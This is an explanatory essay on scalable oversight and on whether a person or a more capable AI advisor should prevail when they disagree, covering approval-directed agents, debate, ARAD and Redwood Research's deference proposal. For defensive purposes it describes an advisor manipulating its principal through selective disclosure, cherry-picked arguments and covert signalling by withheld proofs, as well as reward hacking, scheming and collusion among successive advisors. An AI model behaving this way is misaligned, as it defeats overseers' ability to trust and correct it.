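# Whose judgement should be the default when a person and a more capable AI advisor disagree

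## How the conflict between a principal and an advisor arises

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Many alignment proposals pair a person with a system that knows more or reasons better than she does. The system makes a recommendation, and she decides what to do with it. She benefits only when the advice is better than what she would have come up with alone, but some of that better advice will look wrong to her, as will much of the bad advice. The designer therefore has to decide whose judgement stands when the two disagree and neither can show that the other is mistaken.

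Ordinary use of AI raises the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept its answer.

The *principal* is the person or group who receives the advice and whose goals the arrangement exists to serve. Some writers call the principal the overseer, the expert or the judge, depending on the scheme they are describing. The *advisor* is a system, usually a trained AI model, that recommends beliefs or actions to the principal and is more capable in at least some respects.

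*Intuition* is the judgement the principal reaches unaided and often cannot justify in words. Herbert Simon, who studied how experts think, defined it as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. By going through particular incidents with them, researchers identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, however, he felt each time that he had come to know the man, and he kept this conviction even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.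 Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence in a judgement is not a reliable sign that it is right.

### The engineer and the configuration change

Suppose a network engineer's company is under attack. Her advisor, a model trained on far more network traffic than any person could read, recommends a configuration change to stop the attack. The change would open a route between two parts of the network that she has always kept apart, and she instinctively thinks this is wrong. While the attack continues, she asks the advisor for its reasons, but she cannot follow its long account of correlations in the traffic.

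*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists securing a large computer network among the tasks that may be "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the task nor follow enough of what is happening to judge how well an agent does it.

The advisor may have found a pattern that the engineer cannot see. It may also have made a mistake, and her unease may be the kind of recognition the nurses had, or just habit. Worse, the advisor may be recommending a change that only hides the attack from her monitoring. If developers rewarded the model whenever an attack seemed to stop, such a change would have earned the same reward as one that protects the network. The engineer cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

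The *default* is the judgement that stands in such a conflict unless a stated condition overturns it. If the company's rule is that the configuration stays as it is until the advisor produces a reason she can check, her judgement is the default. If the rule is that the change goes ahead unless she can point to a specific fault in it, the advisor's judgement is the default. The two rules lead to different actions only when she can neither confirm the advice nor find a fault in it, which is her situation.

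The *final say* is the authority to decide what happens. Someone can have it while believing the other party is right. The engineer could have it under either rule.

### Belief, action and authority

People arguing about cases like the engineer's tend to confuse three questions: what she should believe, what should happen to the network, and who is entitled to decide.

Her beliefs concern how likely the change is to work. She may think it more likely to work simply because the advisor, which has a long record, recommends it. If she fully adopts the advisor's judgement because it is the advisor's, without being persuaded by the reasons, that is *deference*.

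What she should do also depends on the stakes. She might think the advisor is probably right and still refuse, because a mistaken change would expose every customer's records, while an hour's delay would do little harm. Or she might think it is probably wrong but try the change anyway on one isolated machine. She might also let the advisor choose, which is *delegation*, without forming an opinion about its next decision.

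Whether knowing best gives someone authority is a separate question, which political philosophers have argued about for much longer than AI researchers have. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund called the step from knowing best to being entitled to rule the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Estlund's view, expertise justifies political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. He allowed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan replied (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", where true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

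Their subject was economists and voters, and the parallel is loose. A government enforces its laws on people who never agreed to them, whereas a company can choose to put an AI in charge of its own network and take back control later. Still, Estlund's point applies to some degree, because proof that the advisor is more often right would not by itself settle who decides. Even people who favour handing a great deal to AI make this distinction. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a handover in which AIs do virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making strategic decisions, while humans keep control of long-run questions of value such as how to govern the Earth.

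### Where alignment schemes put the default

The conflict is built into several of the best-known alignment proposals. Most of them are forms of *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people judge work that they could not judge well alone.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal of their own. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer is Hugh and the agent is Arthur. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur works from predictions, Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions himself. Arthur's choices depend on the rating scale. Suppose Arthur puts the chance of a bridge collapsing at 1% and assumes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0,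 driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate crossing very badly if the bridge will collapse, and staying put only a little badly if it won't.

Here the default is the principal's considered judgement, not her first reaction. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both parties, so the weaker party's judgement limits how good the decisions can be. Arthur would install the new configuration on the engineer's network only after predicting that she would approve of it, given hours of thought and perhaps the help of assistants and powerful computers. If she still could not understand the reasons, Arthur would not make the change, even if it was a good one. This makes it harder to achieve *competitiveness*, the requirement that a safe scheme perform nearly as well as unsafe alternatives. Developers accept much the same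 drawback in MONA, a recent, related training method discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025). They restrict how far ahead an agent plans for itself, and human feedback rewards long-term plans only when people understand them.

Iterated amplification tries to raise the principal's abilities along with the model's. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert and a model that answers at random. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, gives those to copies of the model, and uses their answers to decide on an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to predict the answers that this team produces. Copies of the improved model join the expert for the next round, and the team stays a little more capable than the model that learns from it. The standard for a good answer comes from how the expert divides the questions and combines the results, not from any outside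 measure. Dividing and combining usually involve both facts and values.

In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, so the tests did not show whether people can divide up real problems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which handing out subtasks helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

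During training, the expert's judgement is the default, because she decides what to make of the subanswers. Developers discard the division into subquestions once training ends, and the finished model may reach its answers in quite different ways. An engineer who consults that model can therefore again be left with advice she cannot trace.

Another version of amplification deliberately shuts out intuition. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, the ordinary human helper who reads as much as she can in fifteen minutes to a day, from a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only tiny pieces of the problem. Christiano has speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs, the number of two-word phrases that a 10,000-word vocabulary allows, would probably be safe. The restriction guards against inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument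 or a blackmail threat, that could corrupt one overseer and then spread to the others. But people can use much of what they know only when they see a whole task, which a low-bandwidth overseer never does. In that role, the engineer would not see enough of the configuration to sense that something is off about it as a whole.

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models compete before a human judge. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing. The scheme rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service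 takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one model sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's confidence doesn't end it, because she may have felt sure at every step. The default is therefore the principal's judgement after she has heard the arguments, rather than her first impression.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge, H, can do only polynomial-time computations, in which the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Without help, H can answer questions in the class P. If a model proposes an answer x for H to check, H can also answer questions in NP. If a rival may then offer any rebuttal y, a claim about question q succeeds when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x survives every possible y. With a polynomial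 number of such turns and perfect play by both sides, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In theory, then, a limited judge can supervise a far more capable system.

The human judge is the weak point. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply would work against a false opening statement that the judge already accepts. Recent evidence on this is fairly encouraging for people and less so for machines. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that debate improved human judgements, while weaker models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. (In a close relative of debate, described by Christiano, in *Advisor games*, the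 judge must choose between a friendly and a hostile advisor without knowing which is which.)

Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski, who work on the theory of agents, describe a scheme in which a principal consults an advisor only slightly smarter than she is, under rules designed to keep her from harm on average. A model that imitates the pair then becomes the principal for a smarter advisor, and the process repeats. At every step the principal may ignore any advice she cannot usefully verify, so her own judgement is the default unless the advisor gives her good reason to depart from it.

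Wyeth and Demski came to the plan by thinking about how a person becomes more rational. Someone weighing a new reasoning technique is both principal and advisor. Her "baseline intuition can be thought of as principal", and her search for convincing ideas is the advisor. This search can exploit her biases, because she goes through many ideas and keeps the ones that persuade her. In their view, a person arguing herself into something clever faces a version of the engineer's problem.

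### The three positions

Those who side with the principal's intuition hold that she should act on her own judgement unless she can verify the advice or use it safely in some other way. Redwood Research holds that refusing to defer becomes less and less competitive as AI systems improve. It concludes that people in a hurry will probably do best to defer, provided the AIs are not scheming against them and are competent at work that is hard to check. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a middle position, treating the advisor's output as one more reason for the principal to weigh with her own and never as a replacement for them.

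Depending on which one applies, the engineer would leave the configuration alone, make the change, or ask how far the advisor's record should shift her own estimate and whether the revised one is good enough to act on when she cannot risk losing the network.

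## The case for the principal's intuition

An engineer who refuses a configuration change because it feels wrong may still think her AI advisor is right about networks more often than she is. She refuses because the advisor chose what to show her, and if it is trying to manipulate her, its advice will be wrong wherever that serves its aims. Her instincts can be wrong too, but nobody selected them to make her act in a particular way.

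Wyeth and Demski's 2025 proposal, Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD), is based on this idea. "Adversarially robust" means that the scheme should work even if the advisor acts against the principal.

### How the proposal works

The first principal is preferably a single person whose values people are willing to build on. Her first advisor might be another person with access to a language model. The two communicate through a protocol, a set of rules for which advice she looks at and what she does with it. Software can enforce some of these rules. The protocol should come with a mathematical guarantee that the advice she follows won't leave her worse off in expectation, by her own values.

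Developers train the advisor to give advice that the principal can use under these rules, and they don't reward a brilliant recommendation that she can't safely use. A model that imitates the principal and advisor working together then becomes the new principal, and it gets a smarter advisor.

Wyeth wants theorems that establish which types of advice a principal can safely take from an advisor she doesn't trust at all.

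In the strictest version, the advisor sits in a sealed system and receives mathematical statements that the principal has chosen. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and a program checks the result. The principal learns only whether a valid proof was found and never reads the proof, so the advisor can affect what the principal learns only by failing. Wyeth would later loosen these conditions, for instance by admitting arguments that fall short of proof, but only as far as the theory could justify.

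The advisor has to be only slightly smarter because the principal's defences wear out as the gap grows. Wyeth imagines taking advice from an equally intelligent person in a box who thinks one and a half times as fast. With care, Wyeth expects, one could avoid being seriously misled, because checking an idea is easier than coming up with it and one can drop whatever one can't check. Wyeth doesn't claim that this works with a much smarter advisor. Calculations for a related scheme, in which each system oversees a somewhat stronger one, suggest how quickly things could get worse. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports success rates below 52% when the system at the top is 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer at the bottom, and lower rates for wider gaps. (Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one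 the opponent scores.)

Each advisor can also help the principal prepare for the next. It might look for security holes in the software that will connect her to its successor, or prove that a faster proof checker is as safe as the old one. She would gain little by asking it for a complete proof that some type of advice is safe, since its smarter successor could supply the same proof along with the advice. Wyeth put the chance of a catastrophic failure, though perhaps a recoverable one, at around 25% even if everyone did everything right.

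### Two gambles

Wyeth and Demski explain the rule for taking advice with a pair of small decision problems.

In the first example, the principal can take a sure 6 dollars or a gamble. The gamble involves ten numbers and a one-way function f, which is easy to compute forwards and very hard to run backwards. Each number is the output of f for some hidden binary input. A fair draw picks one of the ten, and she wins 10 dollars if the third digit of its input is 1. She can't find the inputs herself, so to her each number has an even chance of winning. That makes the gamble worth 5 dollars to her, and she should take the 6.

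Now an advisor that can run f backwards gives her the inputs for seven of the numbers, and all seven are winners. She can check this herself by putting each input through f, so she doesn't need to know anything about the advisor's motives. Even if the other three numbers all lose, she will win seven times in ten, so the gamble is worth at least 7 dollars and she should take it.

Suppose the advisor shows the principal only five winning inputs. These make the gamble worth at least 5 dollars in expectation. If she counts the other five inputs at even odds, they add 2.50, and the gamble looks better at 7.50 than keeping her 6 dollars. But the advisor may have worked out the other five as well and found that they all lose. If it wanted her to gamble anyway, it would show her only the same five winners. She should therefore assume the worst about the inputs she hasn't seen, value the gamble at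 5 dollars, and keep the 6.

If the advisor reveals k winners, the gamble is worth at least k dollars, and a pessimistic principal who relies on that minimum gambles once she has seen seven winners. A trusting principal counts the unrevealed inputs at even odds, which values the gamble at 5 + k/2 dollars, so she needs to see only three. A hostile advisor that knew all ten inputs could exploit her by revealing three winners whenever there were three, four or five in total, and otherwise keeping quiet. Over many games she would average about 4.99 dollars, roughly a dollar less than she would without the advisor. The pessimistic principal's choice is always worth at least 6 dollars, and she averages about 6.24 dollars if her advisor is honest and reveals everything.

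In the second gamble, the first five numbers come from a function f₁ that is only moderately hard to run backwards. The other five come from f₂, which is so hard that the principal can prove, given standard assumptions in cryptography, that the advisor can't do it. The advisor shows her that the first five are all winners. This time she should count the rest at even odds:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.50

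She should gamble, although she has seen five winners, the same number that wasn't enough before. In the first gamble, the advisor could decide what to reveal in the light of what it was hiding. In the second it knows no more than she does about the last five numbers, so it can't have held them back because they lose. Her uncertainty about them is like her uncertainty about a coin toss. (The numbers also have to come from someone other than the advisor. Anybody can make a losing number for f₂ by starting with a losing input and running the function forwards.)

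Wyeth and Demski call the attitude that suits the first gamble "cryptographic pessimism". As a rough example, suppose the engineer's advisor shows her that the new configuration protects five of the company's ten offices. If the advisor could have tested the other five, she should assume that the change exposes them. If the advisor had no access to them and no way to work out the answer, she can go by her usual estimate of how such changes turn out.

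### The argument from selection

The gambles concern facts that an advisor leaves out. An advisor can be similarly selective with arguments, trying out many and presenting only the one that works best.

Suppose the advisor wants the engineer to believe something false, and any one argument for it has a 1% chance of convincing her. If the advisor can test a hundred arguments on a good model of her, and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one would convince her is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five hundred, it is more than 99%. She sees only an argument that worked on the model, and it convinces her. But the advisor would have found a convincing argument whether or not the conclusion was true, so her being convinced is almost no evidence that it is true.

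This can happen even if the advisor isn't malicious. If developers reward a model for persuading people, the training process itself searches for persuasive arguments. A person who argues herself into a clever conclusion runs the same risk without any advisor. Wyeth has noticed something similar in mathematics, where bizarre counterexamples keep turning up because mathematicians construct them while trying to force a proof through.

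The best reason for giving special weight to what the principal thought before the search began is that the advisor selected whatever later changed her mind, but not her original hunch. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's work, which shows how often confident hunches are worthless. A hunch that is wrong a third of the time will lead her into some mistakes, but they will be more or less random with respect to what the advisor wants. Moral philosophers use instinct in a similar way when they treat a repugnant conclusion as evidence against the clever theory that led to it.

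The argument doesn't support relying on the principal's intuition in every case, because an advisor that knows her well can also recommend things that feel right to her. Her intuition should therefore serve only as a veto. Her sense that a change is wrong should be enough to stop it, but her sense that it is fine shouldn't be enough to approve it.

It also explains why advice she can verify is an exception. Selection can mislead her only if bad advice sometimes passes her test. A proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it, and an input that f turns into the right number is correct whoever found it.

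### Why ignoring advice protects her

Someone who is free to ignore advice can always do at least as well as she would without it. Call the expected value of her own plan v, which in the first gamble is the sure 6 dollars. If she departs from her plan only when following the advice guarantees her more than v, no advisor, however clever or hostile, can lower her expected value below v. She will often gain something, because even an advisor with different aims usually shares some interests with her and so has a reason to tell her useful things.

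Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, prove a related result for a principal who knows her advisor's *alignment probability*, the chance that it reports what it believes instead of steering her. A misaligned advisor can send any message. The rule that gives her the best worst-case result has a *trust region*. If the advice would move her beliefs to a point inside the region, she accepts it in full. If it would move them outside, she acts as though it had moved them only to the boundary. Suppose the engineer thinks the change has a 30% chance of being safe, and her trust region runs up to 60%. She fully accepts advice that would raise her estimate to 50%, but if the advice would raise it to 95%, she acts as though the chance were 60%.

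Wyeth and Demski don't give their principal a probability that the advisor is aligned, so their rule is harsher. But under both approaches, a principal should discount the most dramatic advice unless she can check it, which is roughly how the engineer's unease already works.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It compares her only with how she would have done without an advisor, so she could still fall behind competitors who take advice that she turns down. It also assumes that v stays constant while she deliberates. The sure 6 dollars will still be there in an hour, but the engineer's network is under attack, and leaving the configuration alone may turn out to be her worst option. Finally, the guarantee assumes that reading the advice does her no harm.

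### Shielding the principal from manipulation

Christiano worries a good deal about that last assumption. *Universality and security amplification*, which explains why amplification might need the low-bandwidth overseers described earlier, defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. Extra helpers don't protect against an attack if they are copies of the same person, because an argument that works on one will work on all of them.

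The tiny pieces that these overseers see are meant to be too simple to contain an attack, and people could test them in advance. One person making up a question every thirty seconds for a working year would produce about 200,000, and ten people about 2 million. Christiano suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as by sampling at random. It should therefore be feasible to find out whether 10⁸ random questions, the figure given earlier, include an attack. With 10³⁰ possible questions, Christiano would feel "pretty unsafe". *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* translates the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into 10 to 38 words of typical English.

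The pieces also have to be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that someone making up questions at random would arrive at Q. Half the time, this person makes up a question, splits it into N subquestions and picks one. A subquestion is then simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions the subquestion might have come from. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each one has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition, but it shows that the method works only if whoever handles a piece can't guess the whole question.

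Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, argued that splitting a task into small pieces can stop experts from using their judgement. His example is a translator who has learned from a huge number of translated sentences and can't put most of what she knows into words. She can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and letting the translation come to her, so she can't use it if the system gives her two or three words at a time. Christiano accepts this and would split up the task anyway. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only suggest looking in a dictionary.

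Wei Dai's larger concern was that people rely on knowledge they can't spell out to understand each other, just as they do to translate. They need a great deal of it to work out what someone means by a request and what that person would object to. Wei Dai expected overseers who saw only fragments to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realising it. Wei Dai's test sentence began "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still", which can mean that a few of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined ones in general were. Christiano sketched a procedure that would split the sentence in two, list possible meanings for each half and judge every combination. Christiano thought it would quickly find the first meaning, but might have to search a very large database of similar phrases or go through nearby meanings one by one to find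 the second.

Christiano hopes that the system could recover its lost abilities by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that this only moves the problem, because an attack can corrupt experts who see large chunks of a task, while experts who see only small chunks can't use what they know. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive, since a simple core of reasoning might become better at understanding people as the system grew. Even if he is right, the system would understand people by explicit reasoning, without using the expert's intuition.

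ARAD has a milder form of the same difficulty. Its protocol restricts what the advisor can send, while the engineer can inspect her own network as much as she likes. But the new configuration is a long message from the advisor. If she reads all of it, she is exposed to anything the advisor put there to make it look right, and if she reads only fragments, she sees too little to form an intuition.

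### Objections to the proposal

When Wyeth published the proposal, one reader doubted that anyone could prove a principal safe from harm. Harm depends on human values, and the shortest full description of those might be the human genome, at nearly a gigabyte. Another reader thought that proving real-world advice harmless would take either a perfect model of the world or a proof that the advisor has the right goals, and the second is most of the alignment problem.

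Wyeth answered that the proof should work for any principal, whatever she cares about, just as the gambles work for anyone who prefers more money to less, so it doesn't have to describe anyone's values. He added that it only has to show that taking the advice is a good bet for her, not that the advice will certainly turn out well. This answers the point about the genome but not, at least so far, the one about the world. The principal in the first gamble knows that there are ten numbers and has seen some of them, so she can work out the worst case. The engineer has no list of everything that a new configuration might expose. If she assumes the worst about whatever she hasn't seen, she will never change anything. Wyeth acknowledges that most of the mathematics, including the design of the protocol, still has to be done.

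Another worry is that the advisors might cooperate. Wyeth and Demski considered whether an early advisor might strike a deal with a later one, for instance by recommending a protocol with a hidden weakness. A critic replied that they might not need a deal, because if all the advisors had the same wrong goal, each would have its own reason to help the next one get control of the principal. Wyeth thinks it very unlikely that separate training runs would produce the same goal, and adds that a weaker advisor would have reason to fear what a stronger one might do once it was free. The advisors also could not send each other messages, and the principal would never let one of them design the next protocol on its own. These precautions are more reassuring than the claim about goals, because developers would probably train successive advisors on similar data with similar methods, so one would expect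 them to have similar faults.

The advisor can also steer the principal by withholding proofs. Even if it can only prove the statements it receives, it can choose which ones to fail on. Each request gives it one bit of influence, so a hundred requests allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of success and failure, or about 10³⁰, which is also the number of possible inputs that Christiano considered unsafe. It is much harder to communicate through a pattern of failures than in English, though, particularly when the principal picked the questions. Wyeth thinks that an advisor would have to be far more intelligent than people to do any harm with a hundred bits, if it could be done at all. The principal can also order her questions to leave less room for manipulation, and an advisor that held back proofs during training would lose reward. Still, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which Wyeth published in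 September 2025, warns that a superintelligent system might fail in a pattern that misleads people about how intelligent it is, and the whole plan depends on their knowing this.

Critics have also questioned the copying step. After the first round, the principal is a model that imitates a person with her advisor, so the scheme protects human judgement only if the copy is faithful. Wyeth and Demski rely here on *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, in which Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction and explain why they think each one fails. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that an imitator captures what a person knows at one moment but not how she works things out over months. If developers add another kind of learning to make up for this, the system is no longer a pure imitator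 and the argument for its safety no longer applies. Wyeth replied that better imitators could learn as people do, because learning is part of the behaviour they imitate. Neither persuaded the other. Wyeth is more cautious on a related point in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, suspecting that imitation with very large neural networks isn't safe by default.

The most damaging criticism came from Wyeth, who later added a note to the proposal doubting that it is a workable plan. The second gamble depends on the principal knowing what her advisor can't compute. Giving the advisor little time to think doesn't ensure this, because a language model has already done an enormous amount of computation during its initial training and can draw on the results almost instantly. Nobody knows how to say what such a model can't do in a given time. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth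 makes the same point about intelligence in general, finding it very hard to imagine how anyone could verify that the advisor in the box isn't smarter than expected.

*Paradigms for computation*, another of Wyeth's essays, explains why theory offers so little help. A trained network is more like a huge circuit than a short program. For questions of any fixed size, some circuit will answer all of them correctly, if only by storing a table of the answers. Mathematicians have proved almost nothing about how large a circuit must be to solve a particular problem. Wyeth suspects that some compact circuits do remarkable things for reasons that mathematics won't uncover for centuries. Wyeth later judged, in November 2025, that finding a general theory of uncertainty about computations would be roughly as hard as solving the main open problems of complexity theory.

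Wyeth still regards ARAD as a simplified version of the alignment problem on which theorists could make progress. The pessimistic rule for the first gamble also still holds, because it never assumed any limit on what the advisor knows. But the principal can no longer justify treating the facts she hasn't seen as coin tosses. She has to handle every case like the first gamble and turn down five winners out of ten, even when the advisor was honest and the gamble was worth 7.50.

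## The case for the advisor's judgement

A principal who follows only the advice she can verify loses the benefit of everything her advisor knows but can't prove to her. In Wyeth and Demski's gamble, this caution cost her $1.50. People who favour the advisor expect such losses to grow as AI improves, until anyone with serious competitors has to follow advice they can't verify.

### Actions that work for reasons nobody can explain

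Wei Dai asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action she didn't understand. The agent would do no better than she could, but she could approve the action later, once amplification had made her more capable.

Christiano answered that she might never catch up. Suppose some action X reliably has good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who approves only what she understands will never choose X. Amplification may eventually let her understand why X works, but by then the agent will also be more capable and will have found an action Y that works for even more complicated reasons.

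In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

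When the engineer can't follow the AI's account of the network traffic, the AI may still be hiding nothing. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it makes good decisions, and the model picks up patterns from an enormous amount of data along the way. The overseer can study the same data but may not find the same patterns. In effect the advisor has intuitions of its own, and the engineer is like a doctor listening to one of Kahneman and Klein's nurses.

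Wei Dai suggested that the overseer might not need to know why something works if she could see that it does. Christiano agreed that people can't do without judging by results, but warned that an agent can fake good results, for instance by hiding an attack instead of stopping it. The overseer can't avoid this danger by sticking to actions she understands, because any action has some consequences she understands and many she doesn't.

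Christiano wanted a way for the overseer to learn everything the agent knows about whether an action is good. He did not conclude that she should give in to the agent. Finding such a way is itself a research problem, and until someone solves it, she faces the same choice as the people with the accelerator.

### What a refusal costs

Refusing an AI advisor's judgement puts people at a disadvantage mainly because others may accept it. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem. If property were perfectly secure, anyone who was worried could use her own land and resources to develop AI as slowly as she liked. In practice, a country ten years ahead in technology would end up with more of the world's resources even without a war. Christiano guessed that without competition the problem might still be a third as large, because people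 would be impatient to get richer. He also doubted that the first developers of very capable AI would have much time to be careful, because other people's systems would be almost as good.

This makes the argument much stronger in some settings than in others. The engineer will lose if she takes an hour to study each countermeasure while her attackers act on AI advice they don't understand and change tactics every few minutes. A laboratory that turns down the accelerator it can't understand misses some physics results, but it can change its mind next year.

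### Handing over the most important work

In their February 2026 Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny apply the argument to the arrival of advanced AI. They expect people to defer on more and more decisions. In the handover they propose, which they call full deference, the AIs' work would include developing and aligning their own successors and dealing with outside dangers such as a rival's misaligned AI or a biological weapon. People would trust the AIs with everything, and would be in serious trouble if the AIs were working against them. Most of this is delegation, since people would only have to let the AIs act, without being persuaded of each decision. In intermediate stages, AIs might do technical research unsupervised while people still choose the strategy.

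One sympathetic reader put rough numbers on the need to rely on the AI's judgement. In the reader's example, a careful company has three months before a rival's AI becomes dangerous, and making its own AI safe enough to deal with the threat would take human researchers 25 to 125 years, so the work has to go 100 to 500 times faster. A very large number of AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and never sleeping, might manage that, but not if they have to wait for people to check everything, because checking this kind of research properly is about as hard as doing it. The reader guessed that methods such as debate might allow a tenfold speedup under supervision, but not a hundredfold one.

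Greenblatt and Stastny set two conditions for a handover to go well. The AIs must not be *scheming* (pretending to cooperate while pursuing aims of their own), and they must be aligned and wise on work that nobody can check. A model that is not scheming could still fail the second condition. For example, it could be superb at programming, where tests expose mistakes, but have terrible judgement about strategy, where a mistake may not show for years. Commercial incentives make this combination fairly likely, because companies most quickly improve the skills they can measure.

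They propose roughly the standard of a group of decent, capable human safety researchers. They name four well-known people in the field who disagree with one another "a huge amount", and they think judgement comparable to that of any of the four would probably be good enough. Worse judgement within that range might make the work five times slower, but it wouldn't greatly increase the danger if the AIs had a moderate amount of time.

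They also suggest that AIs could combine several experts' ways of reasoning. Wei Dai objected that the experts themselves each act on their own view instead of a mixture of their colleagues' views, so either they think mixing is a bad idea or they share a bias that the AIs might inherit. The reply was that the estimate already allowed for such biases, but companies might indeed insist on their own way of reasoning.

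### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AIs that people defer to don't have to be perfect, because part of their job is to improve their successors. Greenblatt and Stastny say that AIs are in the "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each new generation better in all three respects.

Suppose each generation has a fixed percentage of the previous generation's faults. If that figure is 80%, only about a tenth of the original faults remain after ten generations. If it is 120%, because each generation adds more faults than it repairs, there are about six times as many as at the start. An AI is in the basin if the figure stays below 100%. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, and worry more that it may be very hard to reach.

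Staying in it takes effort that could otherwise go into making the AIs more capable. This effort might be negligible, or ten times the effort spent on capability. The AIs would therefore need a lead over less careful developers, though they could extend it by negotiating with rivals or giving away their alignment methods. If the AIs have a good start and a lead of about a month, Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively put the chance that they would manage the risks successfully at over 90%. In a month, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do about four years' worth of thinking.

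### Why they would choose a barely capable advisor

Some people who favour the advisor want to limit how capable it is. Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs only slightly above the minimum capability that the work requires, and no cleverer overall than the best human experts. Wyeth and Demski also ask for an advisor that is not much smarter than the principal, because her defences have to hold against it. In a full handover there are no such defences, so the AIs have to be trustworthy from the start. Greenblatt and Stastny expect less capable AIs to be less likely to scheme, easier to oversee during training, and easier to contain in the months before the handover.

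Waiting for a faster AI would gain little. Suppose people need three months to prepare for the handover, and the work after it would take them 20 months. AIs working 20 times as fast would finish that work in one month, for a total of four months. AIs working 500 times as fast would finish it in little more than a day, but the total would still be just over three months. The first AIs can also decide for themselves whether to hand over to smarter ones, and can think about it for much longer than people could.

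Greenblatt and Stastny fear that companies will instead keep building stronger models and put off the handover, because a handover sounds more frightening. They are less sure that an advisor can be only just capable enough for the work. If the work requires an AI that learns from as few examples as the best human experts do, the same AI could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime and soon become vastly superhuman. They guess that the work doesn't require this, but say the possibility makes deference look considerably less attractive.

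### What people would keep

People would keep the final say. The AIs would be *corrigible* to some group of humans or a human-run institution. They would follow its orders, tell it the truth, not manipulate it, and let it rewrite their guidelines or shut them down. Their broad task would be to get through the dangerous period and hand resources and influence back, so that people could settle long-run questions such as what to do with the resources of space. Greenblatt and Stastny think this is much safer than an AI that directly pursues good outcomes as it understands them.

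The advisor's judgement would therefore be the default, and people would have the authority to overrule it. But by then they might not understand enough of what was happening to know when to overrule it, and because they could no longer force the AIs to obey, their authority would last only as long as the AIs respected it. Questions of value would also come up long before the AIs handed anything back. For example, an AI that lobbied a government to slow down a dangerous rival would have to decide how much persuasion was acceptable.

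### Passing the buck

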